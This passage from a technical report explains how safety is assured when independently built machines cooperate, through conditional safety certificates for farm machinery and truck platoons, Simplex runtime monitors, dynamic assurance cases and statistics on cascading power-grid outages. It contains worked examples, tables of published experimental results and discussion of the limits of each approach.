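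The sectors also measure trust differently, and Trapp mentions separate scales of integrity levels for general industry, cars, aircraft software and medical devices. If a car maker requires level C of ISO 26262 and a charger's maker offers level 2 of IEC 61508, a computer cannot determine whether the offer is good enough until people agree on a conversion between the two scales.

### Conditional safety certificates

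Farm machinery is an easier case because its makers already share a communication standard, ISOBUS, and a safety standard, ISO 25119. A round baler, which a tractor pulls across a field to roll up hay or straw, can control the tractor's speed and steering. *WAP: Digital Dependability Identities* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2015) reports that products then on the market allowed this only for fixed pairs of machines that their makers had analysed together. With 20 tractor models and 50 implement models, this could require 1,000 analyses. If each model carried its own certificate, assessors would need to examine only 70 models.

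A conditional safety certificate, or ConSert, is a safety contract with several versions. Two researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, which later ran the DynaSoS project, proposed ConSerts in *Conditional safety certificates in open systems*. A later article by Schneider and Trapp (2013) explained how to specify them and turn them into models that a computer can evaluate during operation. Trapp argues that a contract with only one version is rarely enough, because independent makers have no common customer to set their requirements. One maker's single fixed demand is therefore unlikely to match another's single fixed guarantee.

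A ConSert has three main ingredients:

- Guarantees describe what the system will do safely, and at what integrity level. A baler's maker might guarantee that the baler will never make a stationary tractor start moving.
- Demands describe what the system needs from its partners. A tractor's maker might require every acceleration command to be within 0.5 m/s² of the intended value.
- Runtime evidence consists of checks that the systems can make only once they are in use, such as whether a sensor is working or a radio link is fast enough.

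Each guarantee depends on a combination of demands and evidence, written in Boolean logic (AND and OR), and holds only if that combination is true. Experts assess the safety argument for every version before the product goes on sale, so the computers only have to check a few yes-or-no conditions in the field.

The evaluation starts with the systems that depend on no others. Each computer first checks the conditions common to all versions, such as whether both machines follow ISOBUS and whether accredited bodies issued their certificates. It then checks the guarantees from best to worst and passes along the first one whose conditions hold. If no guarantee's conditions hold, only a default guarantee remains, which may rule out any safety-critical use. The evaluation ends with the system in charge of the joint task, in this case the baler.

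The conditions can include the machine's location. Schneider, Trapp and colleagues consider the danger of a stationary tractor starting to move by itself. The safeguard needs level d on the agricultural scale near houses, where bystanders are more often at risk, but level c is enough elsewhere. With satellite positioning and a suitable map, a baler could use full automation in a remote field even if the tractor offered only level c. The positioning and the map would also have to be dependable, since an error could switch on full automation beside a playground.

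### Two trucks at 25 metres per second

Trucks in a platoon drive close together to reduce air resistance and save fuel. *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities* (Reich, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) applies ConSerts to two trucks. A human drives the leader, and software controls the follower's speed. The hazard is a gap shorter than the safe distance, which depends on both trucks, so neither manufacturer can assure it alone.

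If the follower keeps a steady speed until it brakes, the safe distance is

d = v<sub>F</sub>ρ + v<sub>F</sub>²/(2b<sub>F</sub>) − v<sub>L</sub>²/(2b<sub>L</sub>),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v<sub>F</sub> and v<sub>L</sub> are the speeds of the follower and the leader, and ρ is the delay before the follower brakes. The follower can always brake at b<sub>F</sub> or harder, and the leader never brakes harder than b<sub>L</sub>.

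Suppose both trucks travel at 25 metres per second (56 miles per hour), b<sub>F</sub> is 5 m/s² and b<sub>L</sub> is 6.25 m/s². Once it brakes, the follower stops within 62.5 metres, while the leader could stop in 50. The follower therefore needs a gap of 12.5 metres to allow for its weaker brakes, plus the distance it covers during the delay.

| Guaranteed delay | Distance covered during the delay | Safe gap |
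|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 2.5 m | 15 m |
| 0.3 s | 7.5 m | 20 m |
| 1 s | 25 m | 37.5 m |

The delay includes the time the leader takes to report its braking. Without certificates, the follower's maker would have to plan for the slowest-reporting leader its trucks might meet. If that meant a total delay of one second, the follower would always have to stay 37.5 metres back. With a ConSert, it can close to 15 metres behind a leader whose guarantee limits the total delay to 0.1 seconds, and keep the longer gap behind other leaders.

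Reich and colleagues use a stricter formula that also allows for the follower accelerating during the delay. Acceleration of 1 m/s² would add about half a metre to the gap for a delay of 0.1 seconds and 5.6 metres for a delay of one second. A slow link therefore requires an even larger gap than the table suggests.

In their own example, the speed that the leader reports determines which gap is safe. If the leader is actually going more slowly than it reports, it will stop in a shorter distance than the follower expects. The follower's certificate has two useful versions:

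- Short gap: the reported speed is at most 2 km/h too high AND the communication delay is below 300 milliseconds AND the follower can measure its own speed reliably.
- Longer gap: the same conditions, except that the reported speed may be up to 4 km/h too high.

With the figures above, an error of 2 km/h adds 2.2 metres to the safe gap, and an error of 4 km/h adds 4.3 metres. The leader can guarantee the smaller error only while two speed measurements work, one from its wheels and one calculated from its engine speed. If the wheel measurement fails, the leader can still guarantee the 4 km/h error using the engine measurement alone, so the follower drops back and the platoon continues. If the communication delay exceeds 300 milliseconds, neither guarantee holds and the platoon has to end.

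Reich and colleagues give the follower overall responsibility for safety, because it is the only truck that can bring the platoon into a safe state when the radio link fails. They also recommend that systems place few demands on each other. They rate the hazard at level D, the highest in ISO 26262, and the checks that the certificate relies on, including any speed sensing, have to meet the same level.

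Trucks also have less time for these checks than farm machines, because a tractor can stand still while it compares certificates with the baler, but two trucks on a motorway are already moving. The following truck should therefore keep its ordinary distance until the checks are complete.

### Passing on the argument as well

A ConSert contains the conclusions of a safety argument but not the argument itself. Schneider, Trapp and colleagues proposed a fuller record, the Digital Dependability Identity (DDI), and regard ConSerts as an "embryonic" version of it. A DDI also contains the reasoning and evidence behind each safety claim, and models of how faults spread through the product. The maker creates the DDI during design and updates it throughout the product's life.

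Fault models can reveal shared weaknesses that do not appear in systems' guarantees. Suppose two charging companies each promise a grid operator that they will reduce demand on request, but both depend on the same mobile network. The fault models in their DDIs could show the operator this shared dependency before it relies on one company to back up the other.

ConSerts can partly solve this problem with a check for independence, which Trapp describes. Each system has a table of the services that each of its own services depends on. To compare two services, a computer queries their providers for these dependencies, then queries the providers of those dependencies, and so on until it has two complete lists. If any name appears on both lists, the check fails. This should work well for a shared network or positioning service, provided everyone uses the same names. It would miss faulty software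 shared by two inverters unless their makers had listed that software as a dependency.

Companies may not want to reveal so much. Schneider, Trapp and colleagues propose a central registry of DDIs, where makers could check in advance whether a new product would work with existing ones. Their proposal lets companies leave out details to protect their intellectual property, but a maker might then omit a supplier's name that would have exposed a shared weakness.

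Researchers also disagree about how much of the assurance argument should be supplied with the product. Wei, Kelly and colleagues (2019), in *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, argue that guarantees are not enough, because a system that adapts may undermine the evidence behind them. They propose that systems inspect one another's assurance cases, with links to current evidence, and that an algorithm periodically re-evaluate each case. The standard they describe for writing these cases can include counter-arguments and statements of how far to trust each claim.

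Trapp would have human experts do as much of the work as possible before release. He would add computer-evaluable assurance cases only for parts that change too freely to be covered by a certificate with a few fixed versions. He considers it an advantage that a partner doesn't need to know how a system's maker assured it, because each company can then use its own methods.

Trapp's approach seems sufficient for two trucks with a handful of known versions. For software that its makers retrain every month, Wei and colleagues have identified a real problem. However, a computer can easily check whether evidence is current, but judging whether it justifies the claim is much harder. The DynaSoS roadmap found no good measure of an argument's strength, even for human assessors. The DDIs that Reich and colleagues put on their trucks leave out most of the argument and contain little more than ConSerts.

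### What has been demonstrated

Trapp reports that his group applied ConSerts successfully in several projects with industry. The truck example comes from an industrial case study and shows that engineers can derive certificates from a conventional safety analysis. But Reich and colleagues give no results from trucks on a road, so the example doesn't show how often the certificates would lead to the right choice of gap.

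On 23 September 2021, after three years of joint development in a project called ENSEMBLE, seven trucks from the major European manufacturers drove as one platoon near Barcelona, according to ERTICO. The partners had already held nine test sessions with two to four trucks each. Connected Automated Driving's *Platooning becomes a reality in Europe* says the tests on tracks and public roads showed that the project's platooning function was technically feasible. This is good evidence that competitors can agree on messages and their meaning, but the project did not test ConSerts, and its partners had worked out their cooperation in advance.

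The review by Ashfaq and colleagues gives a wider picture of research on runtime composition, in which systems find, connect to and coordinate with one another during operation. They screened 1,774 publications from 2019 to 2024 and ended up with 80 studies. Counting the studies they list under each kind of evaluation gives these totals, with some studies in more than one row:

| Kind of evaluation | Studies |
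|---|---|
| Simulation | 36 |
| Prototype | 12 |
| Proof of concept | 10 |
| Testbed or benchmark | 8 |
| Interviews, user experiments or workshops | 8 |
| Formal or static analysis | 5 |

Simulation is a reasonable way to start, because few researchers can run experiments on a real city. But Ashfaq and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for comparing methods. Many solutions were also tested on only a few systems, so it is unclear how well they would work with hundreds or thousands. The review also describes integrating unforeseen systems as a largely unsolved problem.

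These figures cover composition in general and are not an evaluation of safety certificates. The search terms included "interoperability" and "self-adaptation" but not "safety", and the original ConSerts papers appeared before 2019.

### Cooperation that nobody planned

Engineers can write a certificate only for kinds of cooperation they have foreseen. The baler's maker does not need to know which tractor a farmer will buy, but the industry has to define "acceleration command" and its possible failures in advance. Trapp acknowledges that ConSerts cannot safely connect systems that follow different standards.

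Kabir and Papadopoulos, in *Computational Intelligence for Safety Assurance of Cooperative Systems of Systems* (2020), make this their main objection to contracts. They propose that each system carry a software agent that uses DDIs and current data to assess whether the present arrangement is safe. They tested this on a hypothetical production cell with three robots that drill a hole, insert a screw and tighten it. When a robot's drill breaks, the program determines whether the robots can still finish the job, either as they are or by swapping tasks. It gave the expected answer in all six reported tests.

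The example is less open-ended than the objection requires. Nobody knows beforehand which tool will break, but the designers listed all three tasks and all eight possible conditions of each robot, which makes 512 combinations for the three robots. The program searched these known possibilities and never had to handle a new kind of machine. The example also tested safety by checking whether the cell could complete the work in the right order, which is closer to a test of reliability.

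Some systems affect one another without connecting. In the winter scene, the charging company and the traffic signals exchange no messages, so their computers cannot compare certificates. The depots interact through the price and the load on the grid, and the solar plants in Spain interacted through the voltage. To use certificates here, someone has to create a relationship in which one party can make the relevant demand of another. For example, a grid operator could require every plant to have a certificate guaranteeing that it will stay connected up to a certain voltage for a certain time.

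Such a guarantee might have exposed the weakness near Granada, but only if it specified which side of the transformer "voltage" referred to. If the plant's owner and the grid operator had each meant a different side, their computers would still have reported a match.

### Guarantees that do not add up

Even if every pair of systems cooperates safely, the whole group may not. Suppose ten trucks, each 16.5 metres long, form a platoon with the 15-metre gaps calculated earlier. Every follower can stop in time, but the platoon is 300 metres long. A driver joining the motorway from a 250-metre merging lane beside the middle of the platoon may find no room to enter. The trucks' certificates are still correct, but none of them covers merging traffic. Safe gaps between pairs also do not ensure string stability.

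The trucks may also share a resource, such as a radio channel, that was tested with only one pair at a time. If the channel can deliver 1,000 messages a second on time and each truck sends ten, two trucks alone on a test track will easily meet a limit of 300 milliseconds. In heavy traffic, 120 trucks in range would overload the channel, and many pairs could miss the limit at once. Trapp gives the capacity of a shared communication link as an example of evidence that the systems must gather together, because no guarantee from a single system can provide it.

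Engineers can add a property of the whole system to the certificate once they know it matters. A platoon's certificate could include a demand that its total length stay below 150 metres near a junction, which would limit it to five trucks at these distances. A road authority could announce the limit by radio. But as with the depots' charging, someone must first study the whole road to learn that the limit is needed.

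### Partners that are wrong or compromised

A digital signature on a certificate can prove that an accredited body issued it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the product still runs the software the body assessed. Signatures on V2X messages have a similar limit. They allow a receiver to reject messages from an unknown device, but a genuine truck with a faulty sensor will send validly signed messages that give the wrong speed.

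Suppose the leader in the platoon reports 25 metres per second while travelling at 20. It could stop in 32 metres instead of the 50 the follower assumes, so the safe gap is 18 metres longer than the follower has calculated. The follower's radar should detect the error quickly, because the gap is shrinking by five metres every second.

Smaller errors are harder to catch. If the radar cannot reliably detect a speed difference below one metre per second, a false report within that margin would go unnoticed, and the leader could stop in up to 3.9 metres less than the follower expects. Adding 3.9 metres to the gap would slightly reduce fuel savings, but safety would no longer depend on the leader reporting its speed accurately. Reich and colleagues note that the leader can measure its own speed much better than the follower can, so the reports are still useful for precise control.

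The early work on ConSerts gave little attention to deliberate attacks. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015) mentions initial ideas for extending them to security. Schneider, Trapp and colleagues warned that security weaknesses can easily become safety problems, but left the interplay of safety and security to future work. The project that developed DDIs later included security analyses in its exchange format. This helps makers record known threats, but an attacker who controls a product can make it send false evidence about its condition.

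Attackers have already reached many small energy sites at once. On 29 December 2025, they struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, along with a manufacturing company and a heat and power plant that supplies almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, reported that the attack disrupted communication between the farms and the local grid operator, but the farms kept generating. The heat supply also continued.

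If computers had checked each farm's certificate only when the farm was first connected, it would still have looked valid that evening, even though the operator could no longer supervise the farms normally. A guarantee should therefore expire unless the system keeps renewing it with fresh evidence. Short expiry times limit how long a partner can rely on a compromised site, but they also make a brief communication fault more likely to cancel a guarantee that is still true.

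Each farm's behaviour after a guarantee expires must also be safe for the whole grid. If 30 farms were each producing 20 MW and disconnected whenever they lost contact with the operator, an attack on their communications would remove 600 MW at once. On the example grid from the first section, the frequency would start to fall at about an eighth of a hertz per second. It would usually be better for the farms to keep generating and controlling their voltage by fixed local rules for an agreed time. The grid operator needs to know those rules before contact is lost, including when the agreed time ends, so that the farms do not all stop together.

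## How can safety be checked while the system runs and changes?

A check on a running system has to deal only with the current configuration, whereas engineers cannot test every combination of software versions in advance. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* similarly notes that, in software that adapts itself, many values that are open during development are known once the system runs. But a check during operation helps only if it finishes early enough for a person or a device to act on the result.

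### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex design gives a machine two controllers. One, which may be a neural network, performs well, but nobody can prove that it is safe. The other is a backup simple enough for engineers to verify. Before each command takes effect, a monitor calculates whether the backup could still keep the machine safe afterwards. If not, the backup takes over immediately. The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered the design, and a paper he co-wrote in 1998 presented it as a way to upgrade control software safely while a system runs.

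Suppose a driverless van is driving towards a wall at 10 metres per second. Its main controller can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and its backup controller can brake at 4 m/s². The monitor checks ten times a second. Before the next check, the van could cover one metre and reach 10.2 metres per second. The backup would then need 13 metres to stop it, so the monitor must hand control to the backup when the wall is about 14 metres away. With only one check a second, it would have to do so at 29 metres.

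Engineers call a state recoverable if the backup could take over in that state and keep the system safe from then on. If the system starts in a recoverable state and the monitor blocks every command that might lead out of the recoverable states, the system stays safe whatever the main controller does. This guarantee depends on an accurate model of the machine, a working backup and a monitor that runs on time.

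Simple systems similar to this design are in everyday use. Automatic emergency braking takes over from a driver who is about to hit something, and since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with a system that pulls up if the pilot is about to fly into the ground. There is less evidence for newer versions that supervise learned controllers, and the following experiments on microgrids and driverless cars all ran in simulators.

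Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, simulated a small local grid with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. A neural network controlled the voltage of the solar inverter, with a conventional controller as the backup. The researchers derived a function h, called a barrier certificate, that is positive only in states from which the backup can keep the voltage within 3% of its target. Every 3.2 milliseconds (η), the monitor predicts the next value of h from its present value and rates of change:

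h(t + η) ≈ h + ηh′ + (η²/2)h″ + …

It then subtracts the largest possible error in this prediction and switches to the backup if the result is not positive. It also switches when the state is so close to an operating limit that the error estimate might not apply.

To test the switch, the researchers replaced the neural network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the monitor intervened after an average of 127.4 steps, about nine milliseconds before the voltage would have exceeded the limit, at an average of 130.2 steps. In ordinary runs with only the solar panels connected, the neural network never triggered the switch. It brought the voltage to its target in about 68 milliseconds, compared with 102 for the backup.

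However, each certificate covers only one configuration. Damare and colleagues calculated separate certificates for the solar panels alone, for the panels with the generator, and for all three sources. When they disconnected the generator during a run, the neural network kept the voltage on target, but this did not prove that the backup could have done so. A microgrid whose members join and leave would need a certificate for every combination before it occurred.

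A cautious backup can also make a machine much less useful. Perception Simplex, an earlier design for driverless cars, adds a simple laser-based obstacle detector to the learned one. Engineers can calculate which obstacles the simple detector is certain to detect at each distance, and from that a maximum safe speed. If the learned system misses an obstacle, the car brakes to a full stop, sometimes for an obstacle in the next lane.

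Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, let the safety layer use the lane positions that the learned system detects. The car then brakes for obstacles in its own lane but only eases off the accelerator for those beside it. They tested this in the CARLA driving simulator with a parked obstacle, clear weather and no other traffic. To imitate a missed detection, they replayed commands recorded on an empty road. Each arrangement had ten runs per test:

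| Arrangement | Collisions with an obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed with an obstacle in a nearby lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driving alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

In a separate test in another simulator, the safety layer reported the missed obstacle to the planning software instead of braking at once, and the car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs.

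These results assume that obstacles stand still, sensors work and lane positions are correct. Bansal and colleagues argue that a car with wrong lane positions is dangerous anyway. But their design protects less than Perception Simplex when lane and obstacle detection both fail. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane error alone causes unsafe driving, f₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does so if nothing intervenes, and f₃ the chance that the lane error also disables the safety layer. The chance of unsafe driving is f₁ with Perception Simplex and f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with the new design. If these chances are 50%, 80% and 50%, the risk rises from 50% to 70%, compared with 90% without any safety layer. The two detectors count as independent because neither uses the other's output, but they share sensor data, so fog could mislead both.

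### Commands that are safe only for the moment

A monitor for collisions will miss a command that causes trouble later. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave a simulated car checkpoints to visit, zones to avoid and a limited fuel budget. They then injected faulty commands, such as one to skip a checkpoint. Their own monitor predicts whether the car could still complete its mission after each command. They compared six arrangements, with 108 runs each:

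| Arrangement | Faults detected | Missions completed | Runs with a restricted-zone violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0% | 44% | 31% |
| Simplex monitor for driving safety | 0% | 44% | 31% |
| Monitor that predicts driving safety | 0% | 48% | 31% |
| Collision-avoidance program | 0% | 40% | 41% |
| Monitor of the mission's present state | 41% | 44% | 29% |
| Monitor that predicts the mission's future | 59% | 73% | 15% |

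The monitor that checked the present state detected many faults, but often too late to save the mission. The car completed 52% of its missions with one-step prediction and 72% with four-step prediction, but predicting further ahead added almost nothing. In a smaller test with a learned controller, the new monitor raised the completion rate from 28% to 75%.

The backup had already taken over in all 30 of the failed runs that Tsai and Hariri analysed. In 24 of them the car also broke a driving-safety limit, and 21 happened in dense traffic. The backup only kept the car in its lane and slowed it down, without proof that this would keep it safe. The experiment is therefore good evidence for checking a command's later consequences, but it does not offer the guarantee that a verified backup would.

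In a city, the same approach could let a robotaxi's monitor reject a route through a street where firefighters are working, even if the car could drive there without hitting anyone. The fire service would need to share the location in time.

### Estimating the present risk

Dynamic risk management replaces worst-case assumptions with an estimate of the current situation. Schneider and colleagues compare this to the way people judge risk when they operate dangerous machines. The system first assesses its current capabilities, including whether its sensors work and what its partners guarantee. It can use ConSerts for this assessment. It then estimates the risk of its planned action and adjusts its speed or distance.

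To estimate risk, the group developed SINADRA, which uses a Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on one another. The network can include weather, road layout and what other drivers are likely to do. Such calculations can be fast. They took 0.3 milliseconds on average in *ReSonAte* (2021), a similar framework, excluding the time taken by the monitors that supply the data.

A vehicle that uses an estimate of the current road friction can leave a shorter gap on a dry road than one that always assumes the road is slippery. Braking at a constant rate a from speed v, a vehicle needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. From 15 metres per second, it stops in 37.5 metres at 3 m/s² but in 18.75 metres at 6 m/s², so using the estimate can halve the gap when the road is dry.

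If the friction estimate is wrong and a vehicle that leaves a gap of 18.75 metres can brake at only 3 m/s², it hits the obstacle at 10.6 metres per second, or about 24 miles per hour. A more careful designer would rely on only part of the estimated friction. Planning for 4.5 m/s² gives a gap of 25 metres, which keeps two-thirds of the reduction in distance and is still safe if the estimate is up to a third too high.

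Schneider and colleagues would keep a simple, conventionally engineered safety function as the last layer of defence. But if that function is designed for a slippery road, it will brake whenever the gap is below 37.5 metres, and the gain disappears. If it permits the shorter gap, it also depends on the friction estimate, which then needs the same level of assurance as the function itself. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that it is unresolved whether safety measures can be as effective for AI-based models as for conventional software. They also report that the uncertainty of learned perception is often so high that a system reacting to it would intervene too frequently.

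A member's worst-case margin also protects other members. If every car in a line halves its gap because the road seems dry, an undetected patch of ice affects them all, and none has spare distance to stop. An analyst would therefore have to study the effect of many members reducing their margins at once, which no single car's risk estimate includes.

Schneider and colleagues call dynamic risk management a vision and say that work on integrating its parts is just beginning. They have built proofs of concept for some parts, including SINADRA, but these are far from a complete system in service.

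### Assurance cases linked to live data

The depot's assurance case in the first section failed when a competitor moved in next door, but nothing in the document would have alerted the engineers. A dynamic assurance case links claims to data from the running system and flags every claim that depends on a broken assumption. With data from a meter on the depot's street, it could have flagged the claim about the transformer as soon as other demand passed 200 kilowatts.

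*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) introduced ENTRUST, which it describes as the first end-to-end method for developing adaptive software together with its assurance case. Before release, engineers verify the software that controls adaptation and write an argument with gaps for evidence not yet available. Each time the system reconfigures itself, the software verifies the new configuration and fills the gaps with the results.

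One example is an underwater vehicle that has no contact with its operators during a mission. It must take at least 20 accurate measurements for every 10 metres it travels, and its sensors may use no more than 120 joules over that distance. Suppose it travels at 2 metres per second with two sensors, each taking three accurate measurements a second. It then collects 30 measurements per 10 metres, but only 15 if one sensor fails. The software updates its model of the vehicle, tests other settings and finds that slowing to 1.5 metres per second brings the number back to 20. If the software finds no suitable setting within two seconds, the vehicle must stop.

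The engineers can prove before release that the control software will not get stuck and that the emergency stop is always available, but they can gather evidence about measurements and energy only once the vehicle is in the water. ENTRUST stores every version of the assurance case, so auditors can examine past decisions and human supervisors can approve major changes. It assumes that the underlying system and its requirements are correct. It also needs a model of the system it controls, which is much easier to provide for one vehicle than for a city whose systems have many owners.

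*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single framework for design, operation and later changes. During operation, monitors would reopen a claim if one of its assumptions failed or if confidence in it dropped below a threshold, such as 95%. So far, the researchers have built only the design part. When engineers change a formally specified property, a program reruns the verification in one of the framework's two verification tools and rewrites the corresponding argument. Engineers still link the other tool's results by hand.

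One example is a robot that inspects a nuclear store. It slows down at one radiation level and halts at a higher one. Verification checks these responses in a model of the robot, but it does not show that halting is the safest response. If the robot halts, someone may have to fetch it from a highly radioactive area.

Using live evidence also requires a sensible rule for updating confidence. Suppose a detector passes 10,000 checks without an error and then fails ten of the next 100. Its error rate over the whole record is about 0.1%, although its recent rate is 10%. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) uses recent windows of data and reduces confidence promptly after a violation. The method deliberately departs from an exact statistical calculation so that it can respond quickly. It was demonstrated on a traffic-cone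 detector in a simulated construction zone.

### When one member updates its software

Abeywickrama and colleagues also outline what should happen after an update. Engineers collect the changes to the system's models, the monitor logs, any incident reports and the reopened claims. An impact analysis then sorts the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. Engineers choose which evidence to replace first based on how critical each claim is and how much new evidence would cost.

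Suppose a company operates 100,000 home chargers of 7 kW each, and an update shortens their maximum random delay from 600 seconds to 60. The analysis might give these results:

| Claim | Who relies on it | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Each charger stays within its rated current | The maker and the customer | Valid |
| Forty chargers on one street draw at most 280 kW | The local distribution company | Valid |
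| The chargers' combined load rises by about 1.2 MW per second | The charging company and the grid operator | Invalid: it now rises by about 12 MW per second |
| Reserves can follow the fastest rise in demand | The grid operator | Uncertain |

The charging company can flag the third claim using its own assurance case, but the fourth belongs to the grid operator. The company would have to tell the operator before installing the update, and the operator would need time to check its reserves. More generally, a company has to inform everyone whose safety claims use a figure that an update changes, which requires someone to keep a record of who relies on which figures.

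*Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* stresses that required properties must hold during a change as well as before and after it. If the chargers receive the update over two weeks, old and new versions will run side by side, so engineers also need to assess that mix of versions.

These reviews could take 4,560 working days a year, or about 20 full-time jobs, if 20 members each issued one update a month and the other 19 each spent a day reviewing it. Automatic analysis that settled nine out of ten reviews would reduce this to about two jobs. But according to a survey that Abeywickrama and colleagues cite, maintaining safety cases is still largely manual, costly and prone to error, and impact analyses tend to be too pessimistic.

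### Monitors in a system with many owners

In their roadmap, Adler and colleagues conclude that the many new safety approaches can help with dynamic systems-of-systems but are "not sufficient, even if harmonized and integrated". One reason is that some obligations span several members of the system, and no single member's monitor can express them. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) makes this point about groups of surveillance robots. For a power grid, such an obligation would be "No more than 500 MW of load may start within ten seconds".

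The paper also recommends that lost communication produce an explicit "unknown" instead of being taken to mean that all is well. This is safer, but engineers still have to decide what member systems should do when the result is unknown, such as when the wind and solar farms lose contact with their grid operator.

Engineers can avoid relying on a central monitor by dividing an obligation among the members. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) gives each member its own Simplex monitor and splits every constraint between two neighbours into equal halves. In the quarry described earlier, this would roughly mean that two haulers driving towards each other must each be able to stop within half the distance between them. The paper proves that the whole group stays safe if it starts in a recoverable state and every member follows the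 scheme. A hauler without the scheme could still drive into one that had stopped correctly. The proof also assumes that the members are of the same type and have accurate information about their neighbours.

Delays between members reduce the time available to act. In the microgrid experiment, the neural network ran on a computer off campus, and a round trip took 4.34 milliseconds, longer than the 3.2 milliseconds between commands. The delay did not threaten safety because the monitor and the backup ran inside the simulator. If the monitor had also been off campus, one round trip would have used almost half of its nine-millisecond margin.

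Communication between organisations can be too slow for a central monitor to respond in time. Before the first large trip in the Iberian blackout, the voltage at Granada was rising by nearly 0.3 kV per second. At that rate, it would use up the margin of at most 5 kV in Spain's rules in less than 20 seconds. A central monitor would have to collect the data, choose a response and carry it out in that time. The balancing figures that TenneT publishes in the Netherlands are several minutes old, which is too old for this purpose.

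A backup that is safe for one member may not be safe for the whole system. Disconnecting protected the Spanish solar plants from high voltage but raised the voltage for their neighbours. Stopping protected Waymo's passengers but blocked the streets. A proof that covers one plant or car usually assumes how its surroundings will behave. Engineers would need to verify what happens when many members use their backups at once.

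The monitor also needs assurance. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists ways monitors fail, including incomplete coverage, old data, wrong thresholds and too many alerts. Even a low false-alarm rate is a problem when checks are frequent. A monitor that checks every 3.2 milliseconds makes 27 million checks a day, so one false alarm per million checks would trigger the backup 27 times a day.

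A monitor's average running time can also be misleading. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), a vehicle monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average but 4.13 milliseconds at worst. The worst case was acceptable with 50 milliseconds between commands, but it would have been too slow for the microgrid.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends specifying a response, a deadline and a responsible authority for every monitored condition. Within one company, a manager can assign all three. For the chargers, the grid operator might detect the dangerous rise in load, but only the charging company could slow it. The two would have to agree in advance who acts and how quickly.

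## How can a local failure be kept local?

A monitor can enforce only the limits that someone thought to specify, and no list of hazards is certain to be complete. Assuring the safety of a system-of-systems therefore also requires limiting how far a failure can spread, whatever caused it. A fire door, for example, holds back a fire whether it started with a cooker or a cigarette. In their roadmap, Adler and colleagues call the wider aim resilience, meaning that a system keeps delivering its services despite disturbances and does not collapse because of any of them.

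### Measuring a cascade

Suppose each failure causes λ further failures on average. One initial failure then leads to λ failures in the next stage, λ² in the stage after that, and so on. If λ is below 1, the expected total, including the initial failure, is

1 + λ + λ² + … = 1/(1 − λ).

| λ | Expected total from one failure |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

In a branching model, each failure directly causes an average of λ further failures. A small reduction in λ matters most when λ is close to 1. Lowering λ by 0.1 reduces the expected total number of failures, including the first, from 2 to 1.7 if λ was 0.5, but from 10 to 5 if it was 0.9.

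In *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events in electric power*, Dobson and Carreras (2010) estimated λ from 8,864 automatic line outages recorded over ten years at a North American utility. They grouped the outages by time alone. A gap of more than an hour started a new cascade, and a shorter gap of more than a minute started a new stage of the same cascade.

Each outage directly caused an average of 0.29 more (λ), so each initial outage led to about 1.4 outages in total, including itself. But λ rose as cascades went on, from 0.18 after the first stage to 0.38, 0.52 and 0.68, and then levelled off at roughly 0.75. At that value, each outage leads to four in total. Dobson and Carreras conclude that the best way to prevent long cascades is to act on the early stages. With their figures, halving the first λ would prevent half of all the later outages.

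Part of this rise may come from the weather. *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data* (Dobson, Carrington and colleagues, 2017) analyzes 14 years of records with 6,687 cascades, 84% of which ended at the first stage. λ was 0.55 in cascades that involved bad weather and 0.13 in the others. Long cascades are therefore more likely to have involved bad weather, which raises the λ measured in late stages. The method also treats any outage within an hour of the previous one as caused by it, although a storm can bring down several lines independently. Running the lines at lower load would limit a true cascade but would not prevent outages that a storm causes directly, such as those from falling trees.

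A single average also understates the risk of long cascades. If λ had stayed at 0.28, its overall value in these records, fewer than one cascade in 50,000 would have reached ten stages. Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric in utility line outage*, fitted a curve to the observed numbers of stages and estimated that one cascade in 200 reaches ten stages. The estimate rose to one in 100 between 3 and 8 pm, when demand peaks, and to one in 27 during storms.

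"Local" is also hard to define on a grid. When a line disconnects, its power shifts to other routes, which may be far away. *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2015) reports that, in the same 14 years of data, 60% of steps from one stage to the next went beyond neighbouring lines. Half covered more than 100 miles of line. A barrier around one district would therefore fail to stop much of the spread.

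In the first minute of a transmission outage, automatic protection usually contains the fault. *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale* (Dobson, Maldonado and Anitescu, 2024) examined outages in the Pacific Northwest and New York. In both regions, 93% of the connected groups of lines that disconnected within the same minute consisted of a single line. Larger groups still occur more often than they would if their frequency fell exponentially with size.

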